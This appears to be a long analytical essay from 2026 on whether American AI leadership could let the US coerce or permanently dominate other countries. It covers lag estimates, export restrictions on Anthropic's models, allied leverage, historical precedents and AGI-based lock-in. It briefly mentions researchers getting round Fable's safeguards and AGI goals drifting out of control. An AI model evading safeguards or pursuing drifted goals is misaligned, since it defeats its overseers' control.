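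Other figures make the gap look small and shrinking. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by 10 to 15% on average over a year, by 9% in May 2026 and by 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but American sources also publish small percentages.

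Percentages like these are hard to interpret. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one, the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. On Arena's scale, that 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Arena could add 1,000 points to every score without changing anybody's preferences, and the difference would drop to 1.6%. A lag in months is easier to interpret, though it still depends on the choice of tests.

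Tests can also miss important weaknesses. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. The model did significantly worse than the newest American models at hacking tasks. Tests of public models also leave out any better models that American companies may be using internally.

For ordinary work, a lag of this size may not matter. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI had seven models build an online coffee shop. Most of the shops worked perfectly. Building a shop cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35, so Chinese models aren't the only cheap ones. One San Francisco start-up cut its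 monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by using a Chinese model for most of its work, though its founder said he would use Anthropic's if cost were no problem.

### Why the lag is not longer

Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American ones. They distill American models, use efficiency tricks that American companies have already shown to work, buy the same kinds of training data for less, read researchers' blog posts and may benefit from espionage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without all this they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

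The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has made a similar estimate, which Heffernan summarises. It found that having 16 times as much training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the follower recover roughly half of that lead. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of the advantage is worth a little over three months. If the same relationship held for larger advantages, the US would need 256 times China's training compute to be 26 months ahead. This works against compounding, because the leader has to keep multiplying its advantage to lengthen its lead by a fixed number of months.

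Whether American companies can do that is unclear. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they have much less to reinvest. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will spend $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, about 7.5 times the $102 billion or so for the largest Chinese ones. But some analysts think Chinese spending is growing slightly faster, at more than 80% a year against about 76%. The Council on Foreign Relations also calculates that, if the trend of the past decade continues, top AI researchers at organisations in China could outnumber those in the US by two to one in 2028.

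American policy may lengthen the lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be a real change, but it wouldn't show that the lead was compounding. If Chinese companies lost everything they gain by following the leaders, their lag would roughly double and then stay constant, unless something else made it grow.

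A company that depends on copying the leaders can nearly catch up, but it needs its own methods to overtake them. ChinaTalk therefore argues that if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. If so, a leader could slow down for safety without necessarily losing its lead.

Since early 2025, the US has kept a lead of about half a year over China in AI, but the lead hasn't obviously grown, even though the US has far more chips and money. China was still behind in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model came within five points of the top American models on Arena and people announced that China had caught up. The US lead could still grow, because the mechanism most likely to lengthen it has barely had time to work.

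### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An early lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research, and Amodei thinks this speedup has begun. He knows more about this than outsiders do, but he also runs a company that sells coding agents.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of how useful it is today. It is still a good reason to want measurements as well as the impressions of people in AI companies.

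Faster programming also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose writing code takes half of a research team's time, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The team then needs 55% of the time it did before, so it works only about 1.8 times as fast. After that, further improvements in coding hardly help, because the team spends most of its time deciding what to test and waiting for experiments, which need chips that AI can't produce just by thinking faster.

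Even if AI did all the research, progress might not keep accelerating, because ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a month. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last one, it takes three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it needs three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. Nobody has run a research programme without people, so any estimate of how much more research each doubling needs has to come from human research.

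A speed-up in AI research isn't by itself decisive for other countries. If Chinese companies also use AI for research and keep learning from American work, both countries could accelerate together. The lag in months might then stay the same, but the difference in ability would still grow. If AI software doubled in quality every month instead of every six months, a six-month lag would leave the follower's software behind by a factor of 64 instead of 2.

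### What to watch

Most of this disagreement is about things that people could measure, although companies would have to disclose some of them.

- The lag in months, on tests that developers haven't seen, by the same method each year. If it rose well beyond 13 or 14 months while the ratio of computing power stayed about the same, lost access to American work would no longer explain it, and a lead that feeds itself would be a likely reason.
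- The time AI software takes to improve as much as a doubling of computing power would improve it. If this fell from six months to one or two, and stayed there without a matching increase in researchers or chips, it would be strong evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.
- The time other companies need to reproduce a new method. Davidson would expect it to fall as AI improves. If progress became several times faster and copying still took half a year, Kokotajlo would be right.
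- The difference between the models companies sell and the ones they use themselves. The public lag could stay at six months while the real one doubled.
- The time robots and factories need to produce as many robots and factories again. If it stays at ten years or more, even very good software will probably not let one country outgrow the rest quickly.

National income would be a late warning sign, because in Sytsma's intelligence-explosion cases even strong denial usually fails once the leader is five times as rich. For an earlier warning, a government such as France's or Japan's would need to know how fast research was moving inside a few American companies. It can currently learn this only if the companies choose to share it or the US government requires them to.

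## Whether the leading country could coerce others, and whether it would

A growing lead threatens other countries' independence only if the leader can use it to make demands they have to meet. Coercing them takes both the means to harm them if they refuse and the will to make that threat. The US government showed in 2026 that it has some of the means.

### Control of a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how this works in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks for payments, data or trade tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut users off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

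Their best-known example is the interbank network SWIFT. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2018 the US left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to punish anyone who dealt with Iranian banks. The EU stayed in the agreement and forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT is a Belgian company, but it cut off several Iranian banks that November because its members needed access to dollars. Britain, France and Germany set up their own payment channel, which completed a single transaction before they closed it in 2023.

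Frontier AI gives Washington a similar position, since foreign customers send their questions to computers that American companies control, and those companies can keep what they receive. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American courts can order a company to hand over stored data even if the servers are abroad. Officials in Washington may not be reading a French ministry's prompts, but the ministry has to trust that they aren't.

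Cutting off a customer does less harm in AI than in banking if there is a good substitute. A bank cut off from SWIFT has no equivalent network, whereas a firm that loses one model can use another. The harm is roughly the difference in capability between the model it lost and the best one it can still get, for as long as the ban lasts.

### Who lost access to Mythos and Fable

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could fix their software before attackers had comparable tools. Leicht says none of the first organisations to get access was outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) says in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate the model.

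The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, but this account comes from an unnamed official, and Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The new countries included France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

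A week later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went on sale to everyone, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick wrote that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

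Here is who could use each model, and when:

| Dates in 2026 | Model | In the United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April to 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | A few government evaluators |
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5 | All customers | All customers |
| 12 June to 1 July | Fable 5 | No customers | No customers |
| 12 to 26 June | Mythos 5 | No customers | No customers |
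| 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 approved institutions | No approved organisations |
| At release, 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | A set of approved organisations | No organisations |

Leicht wrote in his essay on the periphery that a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. He also told 80,000 Hours that the Fable suspension did not single out foreigners. Both statements are right, because the head start was with Mythos Preview, while the Fable suspension affected everyone.

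But the order applied to foreigners, and Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone only because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With such a check, American citizens could have kept using the model. When Lutnick partly lifted the ban on 26 June, he first cleared some American institutions, which got Mythos 5 back at least four days before any foreign partner could. Other American partners also had to wait.

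The loss was small for most customers, who had used Fable for three days, got it back after less than three weeks, and could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime. The loss was more serious for people defending computer networks. Allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The ban also may not have kept much from China. It followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

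Washington was rationing a product it considered dangerous. This wasn't coercion in the strict sense, because Washington didn't publicly ask any foreign government for something in return. But it had found a quick way to cut off every foreigner at once. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and it had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Officials from other departments did not review the decision beforehand.

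Much of the visible resistance to the ban came from inside the United States. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They had themselves lost access to the models, so a ban that spared American users would probably meet much less opposition at home.

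By September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, without a formal order, not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and the institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had been doing so before release for years. The British testers lost access because of the request. In October the administration reversed it, which allowed the companies to share new models with them again, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

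### What other countries could withhold

A country that depends on American AI can still refuse American demands if it can do comparable harm in return. China used this kind of leverage in 2025, when it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend those controls for a year, along with an American rule that had extended export restrictions to many Chinese-owned companies.

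Among middle powers, the Netherlands has the most obvious equivalent, an embargo on ASML's chipmaking machines. ASML spent about two decades developing its most advanced ones, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. An embargo would stop chipmakers from adding more machines. The ones they already have wouldn't stop immediately, but they would need spare parts and ASML's engineers. The threat is most powerful when AI is growing fast. If an AI leader planned to double its chip supply in a year, losing that expansion would leave it with half of what it wanted, but if it planned to grow by 10%, it would be only 9% short.

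Fast AI progress could also make the threat expire sooner. Suppose that copying ASML's machines would take twelve years without AI, four for design and calculation and eight for building, testing and training suppliers. If AI made the first part ten times faster and the second twice as fast, the work would take 4.4 years. If robots made the second part eight times faster instead, the total would be 1.4 years. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the Dutch advantage depends more on how much AI can speed up physical work than on how clever it is. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, announced in 2025 that it was developing a rival machine that uses X-rays, though getting from a laboratory result to a factory that runs day and night would take much more work.

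The Dutch would have trouble using the threat even now. ASML makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, so the US could stop production too. The US has mostly been the one applying pressure. In 2019 the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship its most advanced machines to China, after American officials had lobbied against the sale.

South Korea's position in memory chips is weaker. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and a sudden embargo would be very painful. But Micron, an American company, also makes it, so the US would need more factories rather than a new technology. South Korea's leverage might therefore last only a few years, even if AI did little to help the US build them.

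Factories give middle powers broader leverage, but it is harder to use. American companies need German machine tools, Japanese robots, and plants that can make the medicines AI designs. A single manufacturer that stopped deliveries would mostly lose a customer to a competitor. If all of them stopped together, they could do real harm, and replacing them would take a long time unless robots could build factories quickly.

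A country that hosts foreign data centres has some leverage because it physically controls them. If 10% of an American company's computing power were in Norway, the Norwegian government could switch it off, and the company might have to slow its research or turn customers away until it found more. But a company that feared this would avoid putting so much in one country, and the host's leverage would shrink as the chips aged.

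Few countries have reached this point. OpenAI withdrew from part of a planned project in Norway, and Microsoft took it over. OpenAI also backed out of part of a British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht thinks developers want sites abroad mainly if they can have them sooner than at home, where a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months. Anthropic is considering Australia and a handful of other countries for a second centre to train its models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. A training centre would give its host more leverage than one that only runs models for customers, unless Anthropic could easily move the work elsewhere.

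Joint action would make all these threats stronger. Leicht suggests that a group including the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could offer the US a steady supply of equipment in return for a share of the finished chips. If the US refused, the group could limit the supply or even threaten to sell some of the equipment to China. He knows of no AI policy that would stop the US from retaliating on unrelated matters, and thinks countries would need more power in general.

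A coalition would also have to stay united. Washington could offer exemptions to members that left, and the first to accept would get the best terms. The coalition would need to act quickly, too. A 2023 EU law allows the Union to retaliate against economic coercion, but the investigation and vote can take about six months, whereas Anthropic had to comply with the June order the evening it arrived.

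### Whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons give France and the United Kingdom a way to refuse the leading country's demands that doesn't depend on trade, provided enough of the weapons would survive an attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could make this easier still by combining satellite images with signals from undersea microphones.

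Small nuclear arsenals would become vulnerable first. Britain and France each aim to keep at least one armed submarine on patrol. If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding any given submarine at sea, it would fail to find a single one 10% of the time. With eight at sea, it would miss at least one 57% of the time, assuming the searches were independent.

But AI may help with hiding as much as with searching. Edward Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help defenders use decoys and false signals to make attackers less sure of what they were seeing. A defender could also react by sending more submarines to sea or better protecting its command system.

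An attacker would also need to be nearly perfect. A French submarine carries 16 missiles. If American defences had a 99% chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 15% chance that at least one got through, and a missile can carry several warheads. The attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation, and it could lose several cities if it made a mistake. No plausible dispute between allies would justify that risk, unless an AI far beyond human ability could reduce the risk to almost nothing.

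Even the fear of being disarmed is dangerous. If French leaders believed that a rival could soon destroy their nuclear weapons, they might prepare to fire them at the first warning. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war, which would be a catastrophe for humanity even if the rival had never intended to attack.

The US might get its way without having to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan, Canada and South Korea have none of their own and rely on American protection, which Washington could withdraw. Britain's missiles come from a pool that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. France is more independent, but a French president could not plausibly threaten nuclear war because a company had stopped selling France its latest AI model. Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion, but they don't prevent a country from becoming too dependent on the US to refuse its demands.

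### What stronger states have done

Whether the leading country would use its power is harder to judge. Four episodes in which one state had a large advantage over another are too few to estimate a probability from, especially since they are famous partly because of how they turned out. But they do show what has held stronger states back.

In 1839 Chinese officials confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, most of which belonged to British merchants. Britain responded by sending a fleet. On Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth, but British steamships could tow warships up Chinese rivers and Chinese forces had nothing comparable. The war ended in 1842 with a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong Island, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars.

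The British government wanted compensation from China and trade with it, but didn't try to govern the country. Opium revenue helped to pay for British rule in India. Critics in Parliament called the war unjust, and the government survived a motion of censure by only nine votes.

The First Opium War is a frightening precedent for middle powers because China thought it had a chokepoint. Lin Zexu, the official who destroyed the opium, believed that foreigners couldn't do without Chinese tea and rhubarb. The British did want the tea, but they could fight for it, and they later grew their own in India, which by the late 1880s supplied Britain with more tea than China did. ASML's chipmaking machines are much harder to copy than tea plants, but an AI leader might manage it in less than forty years. The comparison also fails in other ways, since Britain and China were not allies, and today's middle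 powers know far more about American AI than China's rulers knew about steamships.

The United States behaved differently during the nuclear monopoly that Bostrom discusses, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the US to threaten war to obtain international control of the bomb. Instead, the US proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British supplied the city by air.

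This restraint came partly from principle and a public tired of war, but also from the monopoly being less useful than it sounds. The US had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, probably until 1953. An AI lead could be easier to use, because the leader could put pressure on others every day without killing anyone. The US treatment of Britain may be a better parallel. British scientists had helped develop the bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets. Britain built its own bomb by 1952, and the US fully resumed cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain regained access partly because it had shown that it could build the weapons without American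 help, which is far harder to do with a frontier model.

The clearest case of an ally being unable to refuse came during the Suez crisis. In autumn 1956, Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised. President Eisenhower feared the invasion would drive Arab countries towards the Soviet Union, and he was angry that his allies had deceived him. Investors were selling the pound, and Britain needed dollars to maintain its fixed exchange rate. The US blocked the emergency loan Britain wanted from the IMF and held back a plan to supply Europe with oil.

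Britain lost $279 million of its reserves in November, about an eighth of the total. It announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and about a week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion in support. Britain had had nuclear weapons for four years, but they did not protect it from this kind of pressure. France was less exposed because it had arranged its own IMF credit before the invasion, but it couldn't continue without the British.

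Of the four cases, Suez most resembles the gradual kind of AI dominance. Washington could coerce Britain without threatening force because it controlled something Britain needed within weeks. It made only one demand, to end an invasion that much of the world opposed, and then helped Britain recover. Defenders of American leadership can reasonably cite this as a good use of power, but a French government might notice that the same methods would have worked for a worse purpose. In the following years France built its own nuclear weapons and left NATO's military command, while Britain moved closer to the US.

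The US had a worse purpose in Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 people. A 1951 agreement already allowed the US to keep military bases there, but President Trump wanted to own the island. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10%, rising to 25%, until they agreed to a sale. The US could also have taken Greenland by force, and Denmark could not have stopped it. Four days after the tariff threat, Trump ruled out force and dropped the tariffs, saying he and the head of NATO had agreed on the outline of a deal.

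It is unclear why he backed down. American share prices had fallen sharply, some Republicans in Congress had objected, and the EU had prepared tariffs on 93 billion euros of American goods. Any of these might have been decisive. The episode is good evidence that an American president may demand territory from a democratic ally, but it also shows that allies could still refuse in early 2026.

Greenland had nothing to do with AI, but an AI lead would change how such a dispute might go. The goods on the EU's list were worth about a third of 1% of American output, and retaliation on that scale would matter less to a much richer US. Washington could also threaten to withhold models that European firms used every day. But American AI companies would have a lot of foreign revenue to lose, so investors might panic again. All four stronger states had elected governments, though few Britons could vote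 in 1840. Elections did not prevent any of them from pressuring weaker countries when they thought it was worthwhile. Ikenberry's argument that a leader restrains itself to win consent fits US behaviour after 1945 better than it fits the US demand for Greenland.

### Signs that a country can still refuse

The best evidence that a country is still autonomous would be a refusal that lasted. Suppose Washington threatened to restrict France's access to American AI models unless France abolished a tax on the companies that make them. If France kept both the tax and its access, it could still refuse. If it kept the tax but lost access, the test would be whether its economy could withstand the loss for a year or two. If it gave way within weeks, as Britain did over Suez, that would be strong evidence that it could not refuse, at least on that issue.

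A lack of public threats is hard to interpret, because a threat that works need not be carried out and a government that drops a law to please Washington will rarely admit it. The policies that Europe quietly abandons are therefore a better sign of whether it is losing its independence. Caffarra says, for example, that the European Commission gave up procurement rules under American pressure.

A country's reasons for withholding a model also help show whether it is using access to coerce others. Leicht argues that if Washington lets every American firm buy a model without security checks, it can't think the model very dangerous. Keeping that model from French firms would then be hard to justify as a safety measure. Making access depend on unrelated matters, such as food standards or a military base, would be a stronger sign of coercion. The stated reasons in 2026 were about security, and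 the models at issue were either exceptionally good at hacking or, like Fable, versions of such models with safeguards added.

Middle powers would also lose leverage if an American company could make leading chips without ASML's machines, or if Micron could supply nearly all the memory that Nvidia needed. They would gain leverage if a developer came to depend on their data centres for training and couldn't move the work within a year.

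Acting together would be the hardest part. Over Greenland, Trump threatened eight countries at once, which gave them an obvious reason to support one another. Cooperation would be harder if he threatened only Denmark and offered the Netherlands early access to the next frontier model for staying out of the dispute.

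## Whether one country's dominance could be undone

France gave way over Suez and then spent the next decade making itself harder to coerce. Other countries would have less to fear from American dominance in AI if they knew they could do something similar afterwards. History is fairly encouraging, since every dominant country before the United States eventually lost its position, but advanced AI might remove some of the reasons this happened.

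### A long lead and a lock-in

A country's dominance is locked in if it would survive deliberate attempts to end it, whereas a long lead lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. How long a country has been ahead doesn't distinguish the two. It could lead for two centuries because nobody strong enough tried to overtake it, and a lock-in could have begun only a week ago.

Suppose that five different things could end a country's dominance, and that each has a 0.4% chance of doing so in any year. The dominance then has an even chance of ending within about 35 years. If AI removed four of the five, it would have an even chance of lasting about 173 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the total risk would have to fall below one in a million a year. Permanent dominance therefore requires removing practically everything that could end it, but removing most of those things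 would probably let it outlast everyone now alive. The difference matters to people who define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss, but it hardly matters to someone born this year in one of the other countries.

### How British and American dominance declined

Britain's industrial lead grew for more than a century and then shrank quickly. These are some countries' shares of world manufacturing, in per cent, from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*:

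| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

Between 1885–94 and 1905–13, British industrial output grew by about 40% while German output more than doubled, according to figures in the Modern History Sourcebook.

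Britain lost its industrial lead partly because rivals copied it. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, argues that the countries in Western Europe and North America that emulated the Industrial Revolution were bound to grow faster than Britain while they caught up. He thinks the US and Germany overtook Britain in income per head mostly because their workers moved out of farming later than Britain's had and their service industries improved. Britain also responded slowly to new technology because its firms faced too little competition. The decline went on for a long time, with Britain's share of the main manufacturing countries' exports falling from 17.9% in 1959 to 8.2% in 1988, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1989).

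Britain's empire outlasted its industrial lead. The empire was largest around 1920, forty years after Britain's share of manufacturing peaked. Britain still ruled about 700 million people abroad in 1945, but by 1965 it ruled about 5 million.

Several pressures ended British rule in India. Indians had organised mass campaigns against it for decades, and Britain came out of the Second World War deep in debt, partly to India. A few thousand British officials and officers couldn't govern the country without Indian soldiers and police, and they were less sure of that support after Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946. British voters had also replaced the government of Winston Churchill, who opposed Indian independence, with one that accepted it.

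The Soviet Union lost Eastern Europe mainly because its rulers' aims changed. It had sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Then three elderly leaders died within 28 months, and Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985. When Poles and East Germans challenged their governments in 1989, he chose not to use the roughly half a million soldiers he still had in the region.

American dominance has only partly faded. The US share of world output at market exchange rates fell from 36.4% in 1970 to 24.6% in 2016, according to World Bank figures in GZERO Media (2017), and has hardly changed since. Adjusted for local prices, it fell from about a fifth in 1992 to 14.6% in 2025, according to EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), a report by the Indian prime minister's economic advisers. Much of the decline came from other countries recovering. Fortune (2026) points out that the American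 peak came when war had devastated Europe, China was in turmoil and India was just emerging from colonial rule. The US share fell without any country defeating the United States, which still far outspends every other country on its military.

### Keeping a ruler's aims in software

Gorbachev could let Eastern Europe go because his predecessors had no way to bind him. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that AGI would give rulers a way to bind their successors. They think it could preserve detailed aims almost perfectly, and that institutions built on AGI could pursue those aims competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't say that anyone is likely to do this.

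People have always had trouble passing on their intentions to later generations. A written constitution preserves its founders' words, but later judges interpret them partly according to their own values. An AGI could store a much fuller record of what the founders wanted and apply it to cases they never imagined.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how a government might use AGI to make its dominance hard to undo. The government would write a constitution, train an AGI with the goal of enforcing it, and give the AGI the power to do so. It would keep copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places. The working versions would keep learning, which might gradually change their goals, so the government would reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions still had the same goals.

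Preserving the file is the easy part. Suppose the government keeps three copies, and each binary digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming wrong between inspections. At each inspection, a computer compares the copies and goes with the majority. An error survives only if two copies are wrong about the same digit, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. In a file of ten trillion digits, about thirty errors would still survive each inspection. With five copies, the chance of even one surviving would be about one in ten thousand.

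If the rest of the plan worked as well as this, a ruler's death would no longer matter much. The aims needn't be oppressive, since an AGI could enforce a treaty that guaranteed Portugal's independence as faithfully as one that abolished it. Finnveden and colleagues mostly consider an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up together. One country could set one up alone only if it were already about as powerful as such a majority.

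### Ruling without willing soldiers

Governments have often lost control because the people who enforced their orders stopped doing so. Portugal fought independence movements in three African colonies for thirteen years, until junior officers who were tired of the war overthrew their own government in April 1974. The colonies were independent within two years.

If AI systems flew the drones, guarded the prisons and collected the taxes, the leading country would not depend on soldiers and officials who could tire of a war. The same mechanism could make a coup easier in that country, but here it would work against foreigners. The leading country would also lose few soldiers, and the kind of occupation that was ruinous for Portugal might be a minor expense for a country whose output had grown tenfold.

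Surveillance used to need a lot of people too. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of 16 million. Surveillance by AI would need far fewer people. People speak about 16,000 words a day on average, so the French speak about 1.1 trillion words a day. If a small model could process a million words for 20 cents, processing all of them would cost about $220,000 a day, not counting the microphones and the transcription.

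The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, so it didn't fail for lack of information. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the authorities had armed men ready, but nobody was willing to order them to shoot. Surveillance alone might therefore not have saved the regime. Surveillance combined with obedient machines is much more worrying, because a government could stop protests while they were still small and wouldn't have to ask anyone to fire on a crowd.

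A country that only wanted to keep its lead would have less to watch. The US wouldn't have to listen to French conversations to stop France from building a rival AI, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide. Satellites can see the buildings, the power lines and the heat. Satellite monitoring would become less reliable if better methods let people train dangerous models on much smaller computers.

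### Doing without rivals

Outside rivals have helped end dominance in ways other than copying. France sent money, troops and a fleet to help the American colonies leave the British Empire. East Germans could see on West German television how much better people lived in the West. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government would be more stable than past totalitarian states, partly because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

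AI could put one country so far ahead that no rival could catch up. In Sytsma's simulations, attempts to hold back the leader late in an intelligence explosion usually fail. But Davidson points out in his Forethought essay that a leader that did nothing more to secure its position would, in the very long run, reach the limits of technology and stop growing. The others would then catch up, even if the leader had once produced 90% of the world's output.

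### Claiming the solar system

The leading country could keep its dominance, even if others caught up in technology, by controlling most of the resources, nearly all of which are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that if a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, it would turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources. The other countries would have only a tenth of the total, even if they learned everything the leader knew.

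Davidson is much less sure that a country could become dominant this way. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the resources, especially if the others saw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. Its lead would grow only if being first let it take far more than 60%, and he leaves open whether it would. He also suggests that the leader might overcome resistance by credibly promising to respect the others' sovereignty.

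How much being first matters depends on the speed of growth. Humanity would have to double its energy use about 44 times to use as much as the sun produces. At one doubling every 35 years, that would take about 1,500 years, and a head start of a few months would make almost no difference. Suppose that two countries fill space with solar collectors on a first-come basis, and that the follower grows just as the leader did, but later. To end up with 90% of the total, the leader must have nine times as many collectors as the follower when space runs out, so it must be a little over three doublings ahead. That requires a lead of 3.2 years if the number of collectors doubles every year, but only 3.2 months if it doubles every month.

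The law might not prevent a dominant country from taking resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they extract. And other countries could enforce the treaty only if they still had some leverage over the dominant one.

### Reasons to doubt a lock-in

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might allow a lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he had only informal notes by Riedel to rely on. *AGI and lock-in* is much more thorough, but it still depends on assumptions that may be false.

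It assumes that people can build an AGI with the goals they intend, and that the AGI will keep them. Storing the weights also preserves any mistakes in those goals. An exact copy can still behave differently in circumstances that nobody tested, and reloading the original helps only if it can understand its successors. An AGI from 2035 might be a poor judge of one from 2135 that was a thousand times more capable. If the goals went wrong, the leading country would lose control of its own AI, but this would hardly free the countries it had dominated.

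Permanent dominance would also require the leading state to stay united. A president who fixed American policy for ever would bind every later president, and although each party might like to bind the other, neither would want to be bound. If Americans kept the right to change the policy, the French might still have no way to end American dominance themselves, and for them that would be a lock-in. But American voters could still end it, much as British voters helped to end British rule in India. To prevent that, America's rulers would have to take the choice away from their own citizens. A small group that had seized power could do this, but an elected government would find it much harder.

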